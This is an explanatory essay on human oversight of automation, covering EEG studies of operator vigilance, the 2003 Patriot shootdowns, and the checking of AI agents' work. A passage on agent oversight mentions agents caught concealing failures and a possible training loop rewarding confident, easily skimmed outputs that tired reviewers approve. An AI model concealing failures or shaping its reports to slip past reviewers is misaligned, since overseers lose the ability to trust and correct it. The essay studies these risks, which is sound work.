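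This suggests that a healthy distrust of automation may not keep operators alert. Marta might know that her software makes mistakes and still spend the night thinking about her holiday. But the sample of 16 is small. When each person is tested under both conditions, an experiment of this size will usually detect a difference only if the average difference is at least three quarters as large as its spread from person to person, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect of reliability. A missed obstacle in an experiment also harms nobody, and people may concentrate harder on an unreliable machine when their own safety depends on it.

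People rated the work as less demanding and had narrower pupils during both kinds of mind wandering. Gouraud and colleagues take this as a sign that people had disengaged from the task, even when they were still thinking about it. That would explain how someone can be thinking about the process and still be slow to notice a change.

A later experiment from the same group complicates the link between mind wandering and the vigilance decrement. If wandering thoughts caused the decrement, they should become more frequent as the watch goes on. In *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, people supervised a simulated drone in three blocks, and thoughts unrelated to the task were more common in the second block than in the first or third. In the group's previous study, they had been less common in the middle. The researchers suggest that people knew how long the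 session would last and refocused towards the end. This effect may be weaker during an eight-hour night shift, even though operators also know when it will end.

### A trial with air traffic controllers

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, used EEG to change the level of automation while people worked. Fourteen professional Italian controllers, all men, supervised simulated air traffic based on Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in 45 minutes. At the high level of automation, software sent instructions to arriving aircraft, and the controller stepped in only if two aircraft risked getting too close. At the low level, he did some of the work by hand.

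To calibrate the program, each controller first watched highly automated traffic for 15 minutes and answered two questions about it during the first five. The program treated those five minutes as an example of high vigilance and the last five as one of low vigilance, then searched for the mix of rhythms that best separated them. It used that mix to calculate a score, with 1 for high vigilance and 0 for low.

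Each controller then worked two sessions, in random order. In one, automation stayed high throughout. In the other, the program checked the score every five minutes and lowered the automation if the controller had mostly been in the low state.

| | Automation always high | Automation adapted to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of the session at low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
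| Fall in the score from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Workload rating | 38 | 43 |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. In a 45-minute session, they amount to about nine fewer minutes at low vigilance. The researchers did not test the third row, and the difference in workload was not significant.

This reasoning is circular, because the score that triggered the change in automation was also the main evidence that the change worked. A controller who has just received some manual work will move, decide and look around more, which will change his EEG whether or not he would spot a conflict sooner.

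Eye tracking, an independent check, gave mixed results. Controllers looked at new aircraft slightly sooner when the automation adapted (p = 0.045). They also moved their gaze less often, with 4.3 pauses a second compared with 4.6. Di Flumeri and colleagues had planned to treat more frequent pauses as a sign of vigilance. When the result went the other way, they argued that fewer and longer pauses mean deeper processing. That may be true, but the explanation is weaker than a prediction because they proposed it after seeing the result.

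Di Flumeri and colleagues say they could not measure performance because a controller has no tasks when the system does everything. But they included a few conflicts in each session for the controllers to detect and could have timed the responses, though so few would have made a poor test. Their summary still claims support from performance measures, and their conclusion calls the controllers "best-performing".

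The researchers acknowledge that they ran no session in which the automation changed at random, the kind of comparison Bailey and colleagues had made. Without one, the trial shows that giving controllers some work raises their EEG score, but not that the EEG was a good basis for timing that work. Four of the researchers worked for BrainSigns, a company in this field, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

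### A fast AI and a slow one

Hancock's objection to teaming rests on speed, so testing it requires varying how quickly the machine responds. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) did this with 17 people, whose average age was 24. They wore a virtual reality headset and an EEG cap, and watched the ground from a simulated drone in poor light. A marker appeared over each object that came into view, and an AI then coloured the marker red for a target or blue for anything else. People had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer by pressing a button, and they knew the AI could be wrong.

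| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the colour appeared | None | 0.9 to 1.6 seconds |
| Share of cues set to be correct | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy after a correct cue | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy after a false cue | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that a fast AI causes "blind compliance", in which people follow its cue before thinking. A slower AI gives them time to form their own view, so they hesitate when the cue is false. If this is right, speeding up the AI does harm even when people have time to respond, and a designer could improve a team by delaying the AI's cue.

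#### Speed and accuracy changed together

The fast AI was also less accurate, and the experiment did not include the combinations needed to separate the effects of speed and accuracy. The accuracies below were measured after a false cue.

| | AI correct 78% of the time | AI correct 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue at once** | 50.2% | Not tested |
| **Cue after a delay** | Not tested | 61.1% |

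The two filled cells differ in both speed and accuracy, so the gap of 10.9 percentage points can't be attributed to either one alone. Speed may matter more than the gap suggests. People usually rely more on an adviser who is right more often, so the slow AI's higher accuracy should have made its false cues more persuasive, yet people resisted them better. But this is a guess about how 17 people reacted to an accuracy that they had to work out for themselves. Data for the two missing cells would make it possible to measure the effects of speed and accuracy separately.

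The delay also let people answer before the AI did. Anyone who pressed the button within 0.9 seconds of the marker's appearance had not yet seen the slow AI's cue, so a false cue could not mislead them. The analysis covered answers given within 0.8 seconds, so at least some people were that quick. Part of the slow AI's advantage may therefore come from answers that the AI never influenced. This would still be a benefit of the delay, but one unrelated to hesitation or trust.

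"Blind compliance" is also too strong a description. Participants were right 50.2 percent of the time after false cues, whereas someone who followed every false cue would always be wrong. A better measure of the AI's influence is the gap between accuracy after correct cues and accuracy after false ones. That gap was 36.9 percentage points for the fast AI and 29.2 for the slow one, so both had a large influence. The experiment had no session without an AI, so it doesn't show how accurate these people would have been alone.

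The paper's description of its design adds to the doubt. According to one passage, the light was poor throughout and each AI was used for three blocks of trials. According to another, the six blocks alternated between low and high workload, in the same order for everyone. In an earlier paper on the same task, workload depended on the light. If the light did vary, it could account for some of the difference between the AIs. Readers cannot easily check, because the British defence laboratory that funded the work restricts access to the data.

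#### Teams that never met

The paper also reports results for simulated teams. Baker and colleagues created these afterwards by combining the 17 people's individual answers in every possible group of two, four, six and eight. After false cues from the fast AI, teams of eight were right 74.15 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent with the slow AI.

If eight people who are each right 61.1 percent of the time vote independently, the majority is right only about 73 percent of the time, so majority voting alone does not explain the perfect score. The simulation weighted people's answers by response time, and this weighting, or the way it handled people who did not answer in time, must have contributed a good deal. With the slow AI, the quickest answers were also the ones that no false cue had influenced.

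The more than 11.7 million simulated decisions that Baker and colleagues cite as a source of statistical confidence come from regrouping the same 17 people. Those people can form 24,310 different groups of eight, and any two groups share about four members on average. Regrouping them does not show how anyone else would behave. Real team members would also talk to each other, which might correct an error or spread it.

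#### Reading the answer from the brain

Baker and colleagues tested whether EEG could help a team that the AI had misled. They trained a program to tell from a person's brain activity whether the object was a target, on the theory that the brain registers what the eyes saw even if the person then goes along with the AI. After false cues from the fast AI, the program was right 70.1 percent of the time, much more often than the people were. Adding its answers to theirs raised the score of simulated eight-person teams to 81.77 percent. With the slow AI, doing so raised the score of four-person teams from 85.85 to 92.79 percent.

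Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, had reported a similar result for the same task. A simulated majority vote of eight was right only 42.6 percent of the time after false cues in poor light, while a team that used only EEG was right 68.3 percent of the time. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since even very confident people were right only about 58 percent of the time. But the best individual in each group averaged 82.6 percent, so a team that knew whom to trust could have done without the EEG.

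The results are consistent with the idea that brain activity accurately records what the eyes saw. They do not yet provide a safeguard, because the program analyzed the recordings only after the experiment was over. To protect a real operator, it would have to interpret a single brain response within about a second, and the operator or the system would then have to rely on that reading over her answer.

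### The essay writers

The best-known EEG study of people and AI was about essay writing, not control rooms. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. They estimated how strongly activity at different places on the scalp was linked. The links were weakest in the ChatGPT users, who also had trouble quoting from essays they had just handed in. Many news reports took this as evidence that AI was damaging people's brains.

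A simpler explanation is that the ChatGPT users were doing less of the writing. Someone who pastes in a paragraph does not have to plan it or keep its argument in mind, so an EEG recorded at that moment should differ from a writer's. That difference is not evidence of lasting harm. To show lasting harm, researchers would have to test both groups later on the same task without help.

The study took a step in that direction with a fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Only 18 people took part, too few to settle much, and writing without a tool was new to one group and familiar to the other. The trouble with quotations is a more useful finding for the critique of automation, because it fits the generation effect and can be detected without EEG.

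### One signal, several states

Like news reports on the essay study, operator studies often assume that a certain pattern of brain activity has one meaning, but their own sources disagree about what the rhythms mean. Di Flumeri and colleagues treat a rise in theta as a sign of falling vigilance, while Baker and colleagues describe a rise in theta over the front of the head as a sign that the brain has detected a conflict and is working to resolve it. Beta is taken as a sign of alertness in the controllers' trial, but Baker and colleagues say it can also mean that a person is holding still and sees no reason to change what she is doing.

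The engagement index shows what can go wrong. Suppose Marta starts her shift with the values in the first row, which are invented.

| | Beta | Alpha | Theta | Engagement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 20 | 30 | 20 | 8.0 |
| Getting drowsy | 20 | 40 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Puzzling over two sensors that disagree | 20 | 30 | 30 | 6.7 |

The index falls by the same amount whether Marta is nodding off or thinking hard. A system that responds by giving her more work would help if she were drowsy, but would interrupt her when she needs to concentrate if she were thinking hard. Using more electrodes reduces the problem, because the theta activity that accompanies mental effort is strongest at the front of the head. A program trained on each person's own recordings may also learn to distinguish the two states, if those recordings include both.

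Eye measures have the same weakness. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* lists wider pupils as a marker of mind wandering, but Gouraud and colleagues found narrower ones a year later. The review also reports disagreement over whether alpha rises or falls during mind wandering. Mind wandering also comes in degrees, and people can drive or carry out a routine while thinking partly about something else. It may even relieve fatigue during monotonous monitoring, so a system that suppressed every episode could leave the operator more tired.

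#### How well programs detect it

Researchers score programs that detect mind wandering with a statistic called kappa, which allows for lucky guesses:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)**

A kappa of 0 is no better than guessing, and a kappa of 1 is perfect. The best value the review found was 0.33, from EEG. Eye movements reached 0.31 and heart rate 0.22. Suppose Marta's mind wanders at 30 of 100 moments and the program raises 30 alarms. Guessing would be right 58 times, while a program with a kappa of 0.33 would be right about 72 times. It would catch 16 of the 30 lapses and raise 14 false alarms.

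Reported scores are much higher for newer programs. In *Keeping pilots in the loop* (2025), Yiu, Ng and colleagues described a program that classified the EEG of 24 cadet pilots with about 99 percent accuracy. The cadets flew an A320 simulator from Hong Kong to Fukuoka, with an hour of cruising under full, partial or no automation. Occasionally a screen beside them turned red and sounded an alarm, and the researchers measured how quickly the cadets touched it.

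A score like that depends heavily on how the program is tested. Two stretches of EEG from the same flight share many features unrelated to attention, such as those caused by the fit of the cap. A program can therefore score very well on stretches from flights it was trained on and much worse on a new pilot. The experiment also fixed the amount of automation before each cruise began, so it did not test whether changing that amount in response to the EEG would have kept pilots in the loop.

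### What adaptive automation has achieved

Adaptive automation can work without an EEG by responding to events, such as an emergency, or to the operator's performance. Most researchers who have tested it used simulators. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. Johnson reports the results as *g*, the measure used earlier for combinations of people and AI, and a positive value favours adaptive automation.

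| Outcome | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Handling failures and staying aware | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

These effects are respectable, but there are reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Johnson gives them as approximations, and all three intervals are the same width, which would be a strange coincidence for outcomes that different sets of studies measured. The paper lists only 22 references, several of them not experiments, so readers cannot tell which 35 studies were included. It also reports that systems triggered by the operator's state did best, but it doesn't give the figures.

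Adaptive systems also differ in purpose, which the average workload doesn't show. Some take work away from an overloaded operator, and others give work to an idle one. The first kind should lower workload, but the controllers in Di Flumeri's study reported, if anything, a higher workload when the automation adapted. A benefit from one kind is little evidence of a benefit from the other, and the critique of human-machine teaming mostly concerns operators with too little to do.

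There is even less evidence on skill. None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested how well people worked by hand after the automation was gone. One found no difference compared with fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

#### Leaving the simulator

Researchers have recorded people at work. In 1993, for example, Cabon and colleagues measured the heart rhythms of long-haul aircrews and train drivers. But Bailey and Di Flumeri ran their trials of letting such recordings control the machine in laboratories. In 2007, Boucsein and colleagues built a system that adapted to pilots' heart rate and skin responses, and tested it in a flight simulator. It responded accurately to changes in vigilance, but they did not ask whether pilots would accept it in daily use. None of these trials can show that adaptive automation prevents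 accidents, and Johnson notes that laboratory studies seldom have direct measures of safety.

Practical obstacles explain part of the delay. Movement, sweat and electrical equipment disturb the recordings, and EEG varies so much between people that a program may need to be retrained for each one. Air traffic controllers are easier to record than pilots or drivers because they sit still in a stable room. Gel-free electrodes are quicker to put on but give a noisier signal. They might suit fighter pilots, who already wear helmets.

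Adaptive automation can also bring back a problem it is meant to solve, because each change of level changes the system's mode without a command from the operator. Autopilots that changed mode this way surprised airline crews. Johnson warns that an operator who does not expect the change may fail to take over, and recommends showing both the current level and the reason for it. However, if the EEG reading is correct, the operator is not paying much attention and may miss the display.

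Slow updates also limit what such a system can do. Di Flumeri's program checked every five minutes whether to change the automation, which might be often enough for a slow loss of vigilance but is too slow to help a driver who has one second to brake.

Operators could also take manual control on a fixed schedule, like the spell in every shift that Bainbridge suggested, which would cost less than monitoring their brains. At the waterworks, Marta could run the pumps by hand for ten minutes in each hour, whatever her brain activity. An EEG cap is worth its cost only if switching by EEG works better than switching on a schedule. In the closest comparison so far, Bailey's students performed no better when the switches followed their own brain activity than when they followed someone else's.

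## Checking machines that act faster than people can, up to 2026

A waterworks can hand control of the pumps back to an operator for ten minutes in each hour, because little changes from one minute to the next. An air defence crew may have a single minute to decide whether a machine should fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft while its crews were supposed to be supervising it. People who check the work of AI agents have a different problem, because new work arrives constantly. But the US military has already tried, on the Patriot, several of the remedies now proposed for them.

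### The Patriot shootdowns

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system for intercepting the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where aircraft, drones and missiles all fly and a computer can more easily mistake one for another. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriots engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to take part in every step.

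On March 22, 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and had fired under its self-defence rules. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had also failed. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew.

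Accounts differ on how long the crew had. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from an American advocacy group, gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The UK Ministry of Defence's figure of about one minute to decide deserves more weight because it comes from the official inquiry. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

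So the crew probably had enough time, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. They were also working alone, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Using its own seeker, the missile searched for a ballistic missile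 that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

This was mode confusion, which the new safeguard had made possible. With the launchers on standby, an order that sounded like preparation had the effect of an order to fire.

#### What Hawley blames

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. He puts much of the blame on how the Army prepared its crews. After 1991 it used less experienced people, trained them less, and rewarded them for completing "rote drills" in training. A general described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with somebody at the controls.

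He had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 working paper. A later version, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), adds to Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks. If those tasks have no common logic, the operator may never form a clear idea of how the system behaves.

Hawley's early warning counts in his favour, although he is also the person judging whether it came true. The Patriot crews' experience cannot show how much difference better training would have made, because no similar crews with better training faced the same false tracks. A Pentagon advisory panel partly agreed with him. According to SpaceNews, the panel said that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors. Fox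 News reports that the panel called the Patriot a "substantial success" that appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done.

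The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training, but it did not lengthen the training much. Hawley reported in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script.

### When the work never stops arriving

A Patriot crew waits for hours and then makes one decision, while someone who oversees an AI agent may make hundreds in a day. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what that person would have to follow, including the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it uses and its exchanges with other programs. Much of this appears faster than anyone can read it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that one way multi-agent systems fail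 is that oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

In an invented example of saturation, Marta's company adds an agent that reads fault reports and drafts 30 repair orders an hour. Marta needs six minutes to check each one properly, so she can check ten an hour while the queue grows by 20. At the end of an eight-hour shift, 160 orders are waiting, which would take her another 16 hours to check. To keep up, she has to cut each check to two minutes or examine only a third of the orders.

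Suppose that one order in ten contains a fault, that a full check finds every fault, and that a two-minute check finds half. The agent drafts 240 orders in a shift, so 24 are faulty. The last row assumes that the company can pick out the riskiest third of the orders, and that this third contains two thirds of the faults.

| What Marta does | Faults caught | Faults sent out | Orders left waiting |
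|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each order fully | 8 | 0 | 160 |
| Checks every order for two minutes | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Fully checks a random third | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Fully checks the riskiest third | 16 | 8 | 0 |

The quick check beats the random third only if it finds more than a third of the faults. It may not find that many of the faults that take four minutes to find, such as an error that shows up only when Marta compares the order with an old map. The quick check also leaves her no spare time, so one phone call starts a queue.

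If the company upgrades only the agent's speed, so that it drafts 60 orders an hour, Marta has one minute to review each. Two more reviewers would have been enough for the old agent, but the new one needs five more.

#### Approval fatigue

Many agents also pause to request permission before they act. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who keep approving these requests stop paying close attention to them. Unlike Mackworth's airmen, who missed signals, a tired approver sees the dangerous request and approves it.

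People easily learn to approve requests without reading them. If one request in 200 is harmful, a person who approves everything is right 99.5 percent of the time and finishes much sooner. A harmful approval may also have no visible result for weeks, so the person gets little feedback to break the habit. Urging users to read each request carefully does not change either condition.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

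Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue in four steps:

- Checking an agent takes attention, knowledge of the work and independent judgement.
- Long use of automation weakens all of these.
- Agents make matters worse because they produce too much to read and keep asking for approval.
- Developers may train agents on users' approvals. A tired person approves whatever is easy to approve, so training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of checking worse.

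This position paper reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence for declining skill comes largely from people who used a machine to do their work, such as the essay writers in a widely reported EEG study. An overseer such as Marta has a different job. She uses some judgement each time she checks a repair order, and this practice might slow the loss of skill or even teach her something. The studies of pilots and AI users don't show whether it does, because they tested what people could do without help, not how well they checked a machine.

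The closest evidence comes from Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with developers who supervise coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues report that these developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The interviews show that experienced people take shortcuts, but not that they used to be more careful. Developers may well have treated their colleagues' code the same way.

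Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop in the last step as a possibility. There is evidence for parts of it, since people prefer chatbots that agree with them and researchers have caught agents concealing failures. But to show that the whole loop occurs, researchers would have to follow one agent through several rounds of training while measuring how well people checked it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan unfolds. They also say that agents improve too quickly for people to catch up. The workload does differ, but their claim about catching up concerns the speed of rollout, which companies could slow.

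#### Three months of checking a chatbot

Few researchers have followed overseers at work for long. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied eight university tutors for three months. The tutors read anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and the 159 students on a statistics course, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

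The tutors found the task repetitive, felt cut off from the students and from each other, and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. Faas and colleagues then redesigned the screen. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and tutors also liked being able to share examples with each other. They still doubted that their feedback mattered, which was reasonable because the course used it to update the assistant only once.

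The tutors checked only five conversations a week, found the work tolerable and felt free to organise it themselves. Their boredom therefore had little to do with speed, and slowing an agent down would not cure it. The study had only eight tutors and did not measure how many errors they missed, so it cannot show that boredom made them worse at checking. It does support Bainbridge's complaint that monitoring is poor work, in a setting very different from a control room.

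### Twice the code, the same share undone

Software companies keep records that might show a decline in checking. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that 802 developers in a study of AI-assisted programming wrote code changes at 2.09 times their baseline rate. The share of changes merged into the shared code stayed flat, as did the share later reverted, or undone.

If the same reviewers spent the same total time on this work, each change got a little under half as much attention as before. Critics of automation would expect more bad code to slip through. The flat revert rates don't rule this out, because a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. The invented figures below show how different outcomes can produce the same revert rate.

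| | Changes merged | Faulty changes among them | Noticed and reverted | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 4 | 2 | 2% |
| After, with checking as good as before | 200 | 8 | 4 | 2% |
| After, with worse checking | 200 | 16 | 4 | 2% |

In the last row, the share of merged changes that are faulty is twice as large, but people notice only a quarter of the faults instead of half. A flat merge rate is just as ambiguous, because the code may be as good as before, or it may be worse and reviewers less strict.

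The result is evidence against a sudden collapse, since a large amount of obviously broken code would probably have raised the revert rate. It provides little evidence about slower damage, such as faults that surface a year later or developers who can no longer find a fault unaided. To detect those, researchers would have to plant known faults in the code and measure how many reviewers catch before and after output rises.

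The US Air Force's DASH trials leave a similar gap. They tested AI that recommends courses of action to people managing an air battle, and the service's own account reports whether the recommendations were valid. That measures the software's performance, but not whether an officer with a few seconds to decide would recognise and reject an invalid recommendation. The officer would also have less practice at rejecting recommendations if nearly all of them were valid.

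### Slowing the machine down

The most direct way to deal with a machine that acts too fast is to delay it. ARI wants US law to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The proposal would exempt systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells, and let commanders waive the rule when necessary.

ARI takes its lower limit from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers barely grasp the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. But looking up at a road is simpler than judging whether a radar track is a friendly aircraft, so five seconds may be far too short. ARI takes its upper limit from research in which ten-second delays in position updates made soldiers worse at identifying targets. Those soldiers had old information, which is a different problem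 from having more time to think about current information.

The Tornado crew had about a minute, so a five-second rule would have changed nothing. Their case suggests that a delay helps most when waiting brings new information, as it would have when the aircraft changed course. Otherwise, a delay helps only if the person uses the time to think. Baker's experiment with a fast and a slow AI is the most direct test of this so far, but its design could not separate the effects of speed and accuracy.

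The harm from waiting depends on the task. Uber's one-second pause used up braking distance that the car needed. A five-second pause before each of Marta's 30 repair orders would add two and a half minutes an hour, which hardly matters. For an agent that takes 600 small steps an hour, one after another, the same pause would add 50 minutes.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a more demanding kind of delay, in which the person records their own decision before seeing the agent's. This prevents the agent's answer from influencing theirs and keeps them in practice, but it means doing much of the work twice. Mitchell and colleagues say early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI, so few people might use the feature if a company made it optional.

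### Asking only about consequential actions

If people stop reading requests because there are too many, an agent could ask about only the few actions that matter. Mitchell and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which actions need approval and letting the agent finish a whole unit of work before a person reviews it. If only four of the 30 repair orders each hour could cut off somebody's water, Marta can check those four fully in 24 minutes and let the others proceed unchecked.

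This depends on somebody recognising which actions are consequential, and people can get that wrong. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to be readied thought he was approving a harmless step. An agent that runs many small steps poses the same risk. Deleting one old file may be trivial, but not if the next step needs that file.

The company also has to decide what happens if Marta does not answer. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan on which some machines act only if the operator approves, while others give the operator a limited time to veto. The Patriot's two modes work in roughly these ways. If the operator is too overloaded to respond, a machine that needs approval stops, while one that allows a veto carries on. Approval is safer for actions that nobody can undo, provided that stopping is safe. Stopping was not safe for a crew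 under missile attack, so the Air Force's approval rule could have done so much harm.

*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) recommends deciding in advance when people will step in, based on a review of research and two workshops with experts. Under time pressure, people attend to fewer cues and settle on an answer sooner, although experienced people often have quick rules that work well. Neerincx and colleagues therefore also want teams to rehearse set responses, much as sports teams practise plays. They cite a study in a real command centre in which shifting tasks between people and machines as urgency changed made the work more efficient. Gains in efficiency do not guarantee that more errors are caught, and caught errors are harder to measure.

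### Checking a sample

A reviewer who cannot check everything can examine a random sample and use the results to correct the agent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this kind of work systemic oversight. People look for patterns across many outputs and then retrain or redesign the system, whereas in real-time oversight a person stops or changes a single output before it does harm.

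Sampling is good at finding faults that recur. Suppose Marta fully checks a random 80 orders each shift, and the agent makes a certain mistake in one order out of every 100. There is a 45 percent chance that she sees no example in her first shift:

**0.99^80 ≈ 0.45**

After five shifts and 400 checks, the chance that she has still seen none is about 2 percent. Sampling is much worse at stopping any particular mistake, because two thirds of the orders leave unchecked. It therefore suits work that people can correct afterwards, and would not have protected the Tornado.

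The company can learn about the agent from a sample, but not about Marta. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether her review time falls while her approval rate stays the same, or whether she disagrees with the agent less often. Either change might mean that she has stopped paying attention, but it might also mean that she has become quicker or that the agent has improved. The company cannot tell which from the numbers alone.

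Planted faults, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, are a clearer test of a reviewer's checking. If Marta finds nine of ten planted faults in January and five in June, her checking has got worse or the faults have got harder to find. But the method takes up her time, and Bainbridge warned that operators might stop trusting a system that shows them fake failures. Somebody also has to remove any planted fault that Marta misses before a repair crew acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues add that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff. A reviewer who knows this may start rejecting good orders to look careful.

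### Setting limits beforehand

People can also shape what a system may do before it runs or between its runs, which Faas and colleagues describe as anticipatory oversight. Mitchell and colleagues propose limits on what an agent may do without approval, and automatic checks of anything that does not need human judgement. For example, a program could reject any repair order that closes two neighbouring mains at once, however many orders arrive.

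The main advantage of a limit is that it works as fast as the machine does. It also does not require anyone to foresee every failure. A relief valve on a water main opens when the pressure is too high, whether the cause is a stuck sensor or a mistake by the agent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, which is a good reason to limit results instead of forbidding each bad sequence.

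Limits fail when nobody foresaw the harm they would need to prevent, or when conditions change. Safeguard's firing rules suited a nuclear war at the edge of space, but the Army reused them in a sky full of friendly aircraft without examining the difference closely enough. Tight limits also reduce the flexibility that made the agent worth buying. An agent that reaches a limit has to stop or ask for help, which leaves the hardest cases to people, as Bainbridge warned.

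The evidence for this approach comes mostly from engineering experience with simpler machines, such as relief valves, which respond to a single measurement. An agent that writes emails or edits a database can do harm that no single measurement reveals, so limits will probably work better for pumps and payments than for advice.

### Taking the person out

Checking sometimes adds nothing. ARI exempts systems that destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds because no person could take part in the decision. Hawley spent years warning about the Patriot's automatic mode, but he reaches a similar conclusion about an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, when operators who insisted on supervising each shot closely could be overwhelmed.

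Checking can do harm even when there is plenty of time. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can add their own errors and biases, and in the pooled experiments on people and AI, the pair often did worse than the better of the two alone. Suppose the agent improves until only two of its 240 orders in a shift are faulty. Marta's two-minute check catches one, but she also wrongly changes three good orders.

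| | Faulty orders missed | Good orders spoiled | Bad orders in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Marta's check | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Without it | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The check is then worth keeping only if a missed fault is more than three times as harmful as a spoiled order, and counting Marta's wages would raise that threshold. A check that adds nothing can also mislead people outside the company. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight creates an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means.

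Removing the check also has drawbacks. Marta would lose what practice she still gets, and the company would have no one ready if the agent got worse. Some rules also forbid it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The calculation also relies on error rates that few companies know. Before taking Marta off the work, the company could have a second person fully check a random sample of orders as they stood before and after her review, and count how many she had improved and how many she had made worse.
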